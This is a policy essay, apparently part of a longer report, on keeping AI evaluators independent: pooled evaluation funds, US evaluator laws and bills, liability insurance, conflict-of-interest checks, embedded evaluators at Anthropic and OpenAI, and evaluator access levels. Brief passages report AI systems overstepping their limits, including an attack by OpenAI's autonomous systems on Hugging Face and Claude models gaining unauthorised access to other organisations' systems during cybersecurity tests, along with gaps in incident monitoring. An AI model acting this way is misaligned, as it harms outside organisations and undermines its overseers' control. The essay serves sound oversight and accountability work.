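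If the benefit software fell under this scheme, the software company would pay a fee in advance, based on its size and how complex the test was likely to be. IVOs would then bid by submitting test plans. An allocation committee would first exclude technically weak plans, then compare the costs of the rest. The software company could object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

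The administrator would pay the IVO as it reached agreed stages, such as finishing data collection and delivering its report. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, which removes the reward for hiding or inventing hazards.

The fund has five budget accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents and reviews of disputed findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this spending.
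3. Shared methods and new entrants covers training, proficiency tests and methods that every IVO can use.
4. Public reporting pays for publishing combined results.
5. Administration and oversight covers the registry of IVOs, the assignment of work, security, appeals and financial audits.

The reserve is probably the most valuable of these, because it protects the money for backchecks. An administrator with a single budget would be tempted to cut backchecks first, since no company is waiting for them as it would be for a new evaluation. The third account should help with the shortage of evaluators, though it will take years.

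The scheme's main weakness is that a company can win over the committee that assigns evaluators instead of having to win over many evaluators. Suppose four IVOs qualify to test benefit software and one is lenient. A captured committee can choose the lenient one every time and defend each choice on grounds of expertise or cost. If the administrator draws at random, the lenient firm gets the job only a quarter of the time. Kalkar and colleagues would allow either rotation or competitive selection when several IVOs qualify. Competitive selection leaves the committee with discretion, and a company could time its launch to suit a predictable rotation. A public random draw among the qualified firms would be safer than either, although a captured designation body could still keep strict firms off the list.

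The fund administrator would also operate under the designation body, for efficiency. Separate governance gives some protection, but a minister who wanted quick approvals could still affect both who qualifies and who gets the work by pressuring one organisation. Two unconnected organisations would cost more but be harder to capture.

Compulsory fees protect the fund from the companies better than from the government. Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors. The PCAOB is also funded by compulsory fees, yet it recently lost its leadership and part of its budget. A law could set a minimum budget for the reserve, so that a hostile government would have to change the law to stop the backchecks.

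A full round of bids for each new model might also take too long. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies release one about every two months. The administrator would probably need to appoint IVOs for a year or more at a time, which would make friendly relationships easier to form.

None of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite closely matches the whole design. The PCAOB's fees pay for inspecting auditors, but companies still choose their own auditors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, but it can also let the firm appoint the expert. The Gujarat experiment is closer to the proposal than any of these and is better evidence for it. Kalkar and Chowdhury also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could bid for the fund's money.

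### American laws and bills

Kalkar and colleagues compared US laws and bills on AI evaluators as of October 2026. None of them has a neutral body assign and pay the evaluator. Most create some form of licence or register and let the company choose its evaluator.

| Law or bill | Latest known status | Who must be tested | Who chooses | Who pays | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | The company | The company may pay, at market rates | A court can consider an audit, but it does not decide the case |
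| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | None for the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, every year | The developer | The developer | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026, as a pilot with up to five IVOs | Nobody | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Certification helps in civil cases but is not a full shield |
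| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026, as a study | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025, not enacted by October 2026 | Nobody | No rule reported | No rule reported | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026, which led to the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, twice a year | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | IVOs are immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |
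| FRONTIER Act (also called the FRONTIER AI Act) | Introduced July 2026, in committee in September | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, at least twice a year | The developer, among licensed IVOs | No rule on paying IVOs, but the developer hires them | IVOs are immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

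Only Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it can still punish an honest auditor in the more common way, by hiring someone else the following year.

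Illinois developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so they cannot discard a bad one. A developer that expects a bad report could still dismiss the auditor before it is finished. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

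California's two laws are weaker than some earlier versions. LawAI describes a version of SB 813 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Dropping the shield was sensible because the shield would have made a lenient certificate worth much more to a developer. A court can now give little weight to an audit that looks careless.

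The other California law lost a useful protection. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as they finish. A more general rule against interests that would impair an auditor's objectivity may catch the worst cases, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed period.

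California may add to these laws. The governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The state agency in charge expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

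The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed. It requires an IVO to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the final version first. The department can order another assessment to reproduce a finding, which would work as a backcheck. The bill also calls for a yearly official report on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the AI industry. But its section on IVOs has no rule on when a developer may dismiss one.

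The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer failed to apply it. This gives an IVO good reason to report real problems, but also to list every conceivable problem in every report, because a long list takes little effort and could help protect its licence. Officials would then have trouble telling which warnings the IVO took seriously.

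The bill's immunity clause is harder to defend. After a catastrophe, victims can sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO that knowingly concealed a risk and so contributed to $2 billion of property damage could lose its licence but would owe no damages. Some protection is reasonable, because Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages new evaluators, and a small firm could never pay for a disaster anyway. Capping damages at some multiple of the evaluator's fee would address that concern while still making careless or dishonest evaluators pay something.

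BillTrack50 notes that the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. The bill would probably displace the Illinois audits. The override is also a political obstacle. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

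The Illinois law and both federal texts deal with catastrophic risk, which Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Software that wrongly refuses 2,000 benefit claims a year falls far below these thresholds. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus and want IVOs to test ordinary systems where people use them. For now, the benefit agency could use a California or Connecticut IVO voluntarily, but none of these measures would require it to test its software.

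### Compulsory insurance

LawAI prefers requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a developer's system caused harm, so it would have its own reason to find out how dangerous the system was. It could then charge a risky developer more, or refuse coverage until the developer fixed a fault.

Suppose an insurer covers the benefit software for a year and must compensate every claimant whom the software wrongly refuses. Its testers report that the software will wrongly refuse 0.5% of the year's 100,000 claims. At $3,000 each, the insurer expects to pay $1.5 million and sets its premium accordingly. If the true rate is 2%, it pays $6 million, whereas a testing firm that made the same mistake would keep its fee. The developer can still shop for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that is lenient too often will go out of business.

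This works only for harm that leads to successful legal claims. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants discovers the error and wins compensation, the insurer pays $600,000 instead of $6 million, and has less reason to care about the other nine. It may even prefer that they not find out. An insurer wants to know about faults, but publishing them would invite claims, so its test results will probably stay private unless the law requires disclosure.

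Very large losses are a problem for the opposite reason. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer with only $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It has reason to spend a few million dollars on testing and prevention, though the danger to the public would justify far more. It would probably also cap the cover well below $5 billion. Nuclear power had this problem from the start. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of reactor operators because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe accident.

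Insurers also depend on past claims to set prices, and on their customers not all having accidents at once. AI has little claims history. If 50 agencies use software built on the same language model, one faulty update could produce claims from all 50 in the same week. A government could cover losses above some limit and charge developers for the coverage, but it would then carry most of the risk and need its own evaluators to judge that risk.

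Insurance therefore suits harms that are fairly common, moderate in size and easy for victims to prove, such as a wrong dose recorded by a medical transcription system. It is a poor main safeguard against catastrophes or wrongly refused benefit claims. The usual remedy for a wrong refusal is an appeal that restores the benefit, and no insurer pays for that.

### An arrangement for the benefit agency

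The state where the benefit agency operates should use a small version of the compulsory pool, run by the state audit office. The audit office would draw a testing firm at random from a list of qualified firms and pay it a flat fee. Only the audit office could dismiss the firm. The software company could object to a firm only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skill.

One agency doesn't buy enough AI software to support a pool, so the state should include every agency that uses AI in important decisions about people. Suppose these agencies need 20 tests a year at $200,000 each and together spend $200 million a year on such systems. A 2.5% levy on those purchases would raise $5 million, which would pay for the tests and leave $1 million for backchecks and administration. Five qualified firms would each get about four tests a year, which is enough work to be worth having,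 and none of it would depend on pleasing a particular developer.

The state could charge the software companies instead, but they would add most of the cost to their prices, so taxpayers would pay in either case. A levy spares small companies from having to find $200,000 before they have made a sale. The legislature should make the levy automatic, so that an agency cannot withhold the money after a bad report.

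Ideally, the audit office would not also decide which firms qualify. California's law requires the state to prepare by 2028 to designate IVOs. Once it has designated them, other states could accept firms on its list that also show they understand benefit law. Until then, the audit office will have to check qualifications itself, and it should publish the list of qualified firms, its reasons for rejecting any firm and the result of each draw. Complaints about its choices should go to somebody outside the office, such as an administrative judge.

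The other arrangements fit this case less well. If the software company picked its own tester from a licensed list, the tester would be more competent but would still have a motive to be lenient. Government staff could do all the testing if the audit office had the specialists, and a large state might eventually prefer that. Charities may do valuable extra tests, but they depend on grants that may not arrive, so an agency can't plan a launch around their work.

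The pool would still fail if the assigned firm couldn't get the evidence it needed. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely or on time, which delayed later audits. The benefit agency should therefore write the evaluator's right to data into the purchase contract, while the company still wants the sale.

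## Checking an AI evaluator's independence

Before the state audit office adds a testing firm to its list, it has to check whether the firm has a reason to prefer one result. Choosing a firm at random offers little protection if every firm in the draw also sells services to the software company, or if the person who writes the report is about to take a job there.

The audit office should start by listing everyone who can influence the report, including the testers, their managers and the evaluator's main funders. It can then ask what each of them would gain or lose from a favourable report and from an adverse one.

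| Tie | What to ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income | How much comes from the developer, its owners or its rivals, including free services? | Three years of accounts, contracts and donors' names |
| Equity | Who holds shares or options in the developer or a rival? | Signed declarations with amounts, covering spouses and major donors |
| Other business | What else does the evaluator sell to the developer, or hope to sell? | Client lists, open bids and any talks about a merger |
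| Staff moves | Who has worked for the developer in the past four years, or discussed a job there? | Work histories, and declarations that staff update until publication |
| Family and social ties | Is anyone close to a person whose work they are judging? | Private declarations to someone outside the team |
| Shared beliefs | Had the evaluator taken a side before it tested anything? | Past publications, and the hazards missing from its test plan |
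| Control over publication | Who can delay, cut or stop the report? | The contract and a list of redactions |
| Being invited back | Who decides on the next assignment, and what happened after the last adverse finding? | Contract terms and the history of earlier evaluators |

Once the audit office knows of a tie, it can publish the tie, take the person off the evaluation or choose another firm. Publishing the tie warns readers but doesn't remove the motive for bias, so it is enough only when the tie is weak.

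### Money and shares

Declarations of financial interests need to state amounts. If an adverse report lowers the software company's share price by 5%, a tester with $5,000 of its shares loses $250, while one with $2 million loses $100,000. Indirect holdings usually matter less. Epoch AI, a research group, discloses on its *Support us* page that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. A bad result for one model would barely affect such a portfolio, but a finding that frightened investors about the whole industry might affect it more.

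When an evaluator is large, a client's share of its total income can understate how much the team doing the work depends on that client. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners in Houston who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm did. The audit office should therefore ask how much the team running the test depends on the client.

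An evaluator's other business with the company it evaluates can also undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose a testing firm makes $600,000 a year from security work for the software company. If reporting an adverse finding raises the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, doing so costs the firm $180,000 a year on average, even though the software company had no say in who ran the test.

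An evaluator may also gain from a developer's failure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any stake a competitor holds. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on related recommendations.

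### Jobs, family and friends

Under AEF-1, an evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or its direct competitors. The evaluator can truthfully answer no even if a tester left the developer last month or is considering a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

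This gap has appeared in real cases. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so readers could learn about them, but not from the answer to the standard's question. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

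A job offer is the more serious of these ties, because the developer can still withdraw it. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 a year and hopes to get an $800,000 job at the developer. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that job by 10 percentage points, the report costs the tester $60,000 a year on average. Someone who has left the developer and sold all their shares does not risk this loss, though they may find it hard to criticise work they contributed to.

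Whether a family tie compromises a tester's independence depends on what the relative does. A tester whose husband owns stock in the developer gains or loses money along with him, and one whose sister designed the system may not want to call it unsafe. A cousin who works in the developer's catering department is unlikely to affect the tester's judgement.

### The funders behind outside tests

A developer usually publishes a *system card* with a new AI model, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation responsible for it, then traced that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outside evaluators were responsible for the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

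The same evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. The same few charities, companies and governments also recur among the funders. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched at random, so losing one funder could weaken several evaluators at once. This concentration does not show that funders influence findings, since a charity interested in AI safety will naturally support several groups that test for it.

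The map can include only what the parties disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the map misses any outside test they don't mention. If developers left out one outside test in three, the true number of outside tests would be about 249 instead of 166, and the internal share would be 59%. Developers may also leave out internal tests, which would make the true internal share higher. Anonymous donations, free use of models and money that passes through another charity are also easy to miss. A count of evaluations also gives a quick run of a public benchmark the same weight as an investigation that took months.

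### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested AI models from outside the companies that made them. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving groups such as METR this access. The groups would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

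Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

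Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to corporate customers. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run the partnership may depend on it for their careers.

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use the company's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

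On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
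2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit.
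4. The developer does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter's signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups that would gain work if developers followed its advice. Their interest is a reason to read the letter carefully, though several of its conditions restrict evaluators as much as developers. Accenture would have difficulty meeting the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic.

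OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they show how far the programme is from the letter's conditions. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

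The power to approve staff lets OpenAI screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but a developer could also use it to keep out the most critical testers. A contract should require the developer to give its reasons for rejecting anyone in writing to somebody outside the company.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, so in OpenAI it may be evaluating one of its shareholder's main rivals. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests that money does not determine all its decisions. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The findings may be useful to OpenAI,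 but they are weaker evidence for the public than a report from an evaluator with no such history.

### The dispute over METR

METR, a non-profit with about 35 employees, works inside both companies and has attracted much of the criticism. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

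The critics also point to METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the research group that METR split off from. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits he cannot prove it.

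Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to most of the Forum's members. Many of them developed with funding from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. Staff move between AI companies, the movement's charities and the evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, was previously an adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at one of these charities. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies.

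Evaluators can also have personal ties to AI developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, says Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished.

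METR's main reply is that it does not accept payment from the leading developers for evaluations. Its money comes from donors, including a group whose support it gained in 2024, as METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder adds that it must compete with those developers for staff, because their arguments about safety have become hard to follow without current technical knowledge. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to testing their models.

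METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. Under its conflict policy, staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether an outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but someone other than METR's own staff should apply it. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts in public, which would cost little compared with what is at stake.

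An evaluator that refuses cash from AI developers can still depend on them in part. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Without these, it would have to pay for tokens or run fewer tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats such credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, but counts a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant runs.

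Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in established industries, though others think they should work unpaid. Payment lets an evaluator grow without relying on a few donors, but the developer can threaten to withdraw it. A pooled fund would provide the money without that drawback.

### Which ties could change a finding

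A tie could plausibly change a finding if someone with influence over the report would lose something valuable by being honest and readers would struggle to notice the change.

Dependence on being invited back meets both conditions. METR's donors might keep paying after a quarrel with Anthropic, but METR could not continue the same work without access. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that, for evaluators in general, the developer controls the terms whether it invites them or pays them. Pending job offers, large shareholdings and other contracts with the developer are similarly risky. An evaluator can usually remove these by taking one person off the team or giving up a contract, but it can't evaluate a company's internal systems without the company's cooperation unless a law requires access.

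There is some evidence that METR has resisted this pressure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI still chose it for the November programme. These cases show that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions without losing access, but not whether it would have written something harsher if access had been guaranteed.

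Control over publication affects what readers learn, even if the evaluator's opinion stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing. That right is valuable because it lets readers give the conclusions less weight, but they still have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR's other ties therefore matter more than they would if anyone could repeat the work.

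The links through donors seem less likely to change a particular finding. A donor with $500 million in Anthropic shares would lose $5 million if an adverse report lowered their value by 1%, so the donor has a motive. But it would also have to make its wishes known, and the evaluator would have to act on them. The audit office can look for signs of this, such as short grants, conditions on what the evaluator publishes, or a donor that reads drafts. Without such signs, a shared donor mainly damages public trust.

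The effect of friendship on an evaluator's independence is harder to judge. Few people would hide a serious hazard for a friend, but many would give a friend's explanation the benefit of the doubt. An evaluator can limit this by writing down in advance what would count as a failure, and by having someone without those friendships review the conclusions.

Shared beliefs could bias a finding in either direction. Evaluators who fear an AI catastrophe may see danger in ambiguous evidence, or they may trust a company whose staff share their fears. These beliefs probably affect what evaluators choose to test more than what they conclude. A group that worries about AI escaping human control is unlikely to start by testing whether a system wrongly refuses benefit claims. A second evaluator with the same training, donors and friends does little to correct this, because it will probably overlook the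 same things.

Public trust in an evaluator matters even when its ties have not affected its findings. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. They can cite a shared donor or a marriage to dismiss an accurate report.

### Talking to employees

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also said that OpenAI seems to let only two of its four evaluators talk to its employees. An employee who is unsure which conversations are safe will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed.

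OpenAI's November programme sets formal rules for these conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

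Clear rules could protect employees by telling them what they may say. But they also let the company know who is talking, which is a problem for employees with bad news to report. The open letter asks for evaluators to be protected against retaliation but does not mention protecting the employees who help them. The benefit agency's purchase contract should allow the software company's engineers to answer the evaluator's questions privately and forbid the company to punish them for truthful answers.

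### Government evaluators

A government institute does not need a developer's money, but its staff may still have reasons to prefer one finding. The audit office would therefore ask about ministers and officials instead of clients and sales: who sets the institute's budget, who can dismiss its head, and whether its parent department promotes AI or buys it from the developer.

Political pressure is rarely written into a contract, so the evidence has to come from what officials do. An outsider can compare the institute's test plans with its published reports to see which results are missing. It is a warning sign if budget cuts or dismissals soon follow an adverse finding, or if ministers edit or delay reports. The US centre's reported halt to publishing in 2026 would count against its independence, however good its tests are. Staff who used to work for AI developers, or who have pending job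 offers from them, raise the same concerns as they do at METR.

An institute can also depend on other governments. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Kenya's institute may have had no tie to any developer, but it would have struggled to repeat the test if it doubted the result.

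The state audit office should answer these questions about itself before it asks them of testing firms. If the governor who promised $10 million in savings can dismiss the state auditor, the auditor could lose their job for an honest report on the benefit software. The auditor has much less to fear if the legislature appoints them for a fixed term and their budget is set before testing starts.

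## Access, test size and the limits of a finding

An evaluator with no reason to distort its findings can still mislead people. Suppose the state audit office assigns an honest testing firm to the benefit-screening software. The firm runs 300 old claims through it, finds no wrong refusals and reports that result. The agency then tells its minister that the software is safe for all 100,000 claims a year. The firm's report is accurate, but the firm may have seen too little of the system, tested too few claims, or tested a version that the agency won't use.

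### What an evaluator can learn from each kind of access

Many outside evaluators of AI models have only black-box access, which means they can send the system questions and read its answers. For the benefit agency, this is enough to count wrong refusals in a sample of claims, but often not enough to explain them. If the software wrongly refuses a claimant who worked in two states, the firm can't tell whether the language model misread her payslips or the software company wrote a bad rule, so it can't predict which other claimants the same fault will affect.

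Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safety filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Developers can solve this by giving evaluators a version that doesn't refuse requests, but a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. In the benefit case, someone with a test account could submit invented claims until they learned which ones the software accepts.

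Some evaluators can also see the model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Partial access might include the probability the model gave to each possible answer. An evaluator could then tell an approval with a probability of 99% from one with 51%, which a small change in wording might turn into a refusal. With full access, an evaluator can also retrain the model, for instance to test whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability. But researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its internals, and the internals don't show whether a tired caseworker will check the model's recommendation.

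The worst security risk of full access is theft, because a thief with the complete model can run it without any safeguards. Partial access is safer, though Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out some of a model's design from its probabilities. A developer can reduce both risks by letting evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model. In the benefit case, the software company could not grant this access because the language model belongs to a larger firm, but evaluators can count wrong refusals without it.

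Company documents and staff can reveal what the developer tested and which faults it already knows about. An engineer might mention that the software ignores the second page of long payslips, a fault that 300 test claims could easily miss. But documents and interviews give the company's own account, and a policy that describes a filter doesn't prove that the filter works. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in an automatic filter for chemical and biological risks. Access to documents and staff can also leak trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

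Records of use show how the system treated real people, who fill in forms in ways that testers don't think of. The benefit agency's records would include refusals, appeals and cases in which a caseworker overruled the software. They are the best evidence of harm after launch, but they don't exist before it. Some errors also don't show up in them, because a wrongly refused claimant who never appeals looks the same as a correctly refused one. A leak would expose claimants' incomes and illnesses, so the evaluator should read the records on the agency's own computers, through accounts that expire when the job ends.

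Large collections of records are also hard to search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company found while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still catch all four known ones about 6% of the time.

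A short evaluation period limits what an evaluator can do with any of this access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff. An evaluator who finds a strange result on the fourth day of a five-day evaluation can report it but probably can't trace its cause.

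The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that answers and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while full access may be needed when a decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Developers may object that access would create security risks, and they are sometimes right. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project that Google supported, makes these objections easier to judge. It distinguishes six types of access and seven risks, such as theft of the model or accounts that stay open too long, and rates each risk for each type. A planner can ask a developer who refuses access to name the risk and explain why the usual safeguard wouldn't work.

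### Writing the evaluation boundary

Every finding has an *evaluation boundary*, meaning the system version, setting, uses and people the finding applies to. The testing firm could write the boundary for the benefit software like this.

| | The finding covers | The finding does not cover |
|---|---|---|
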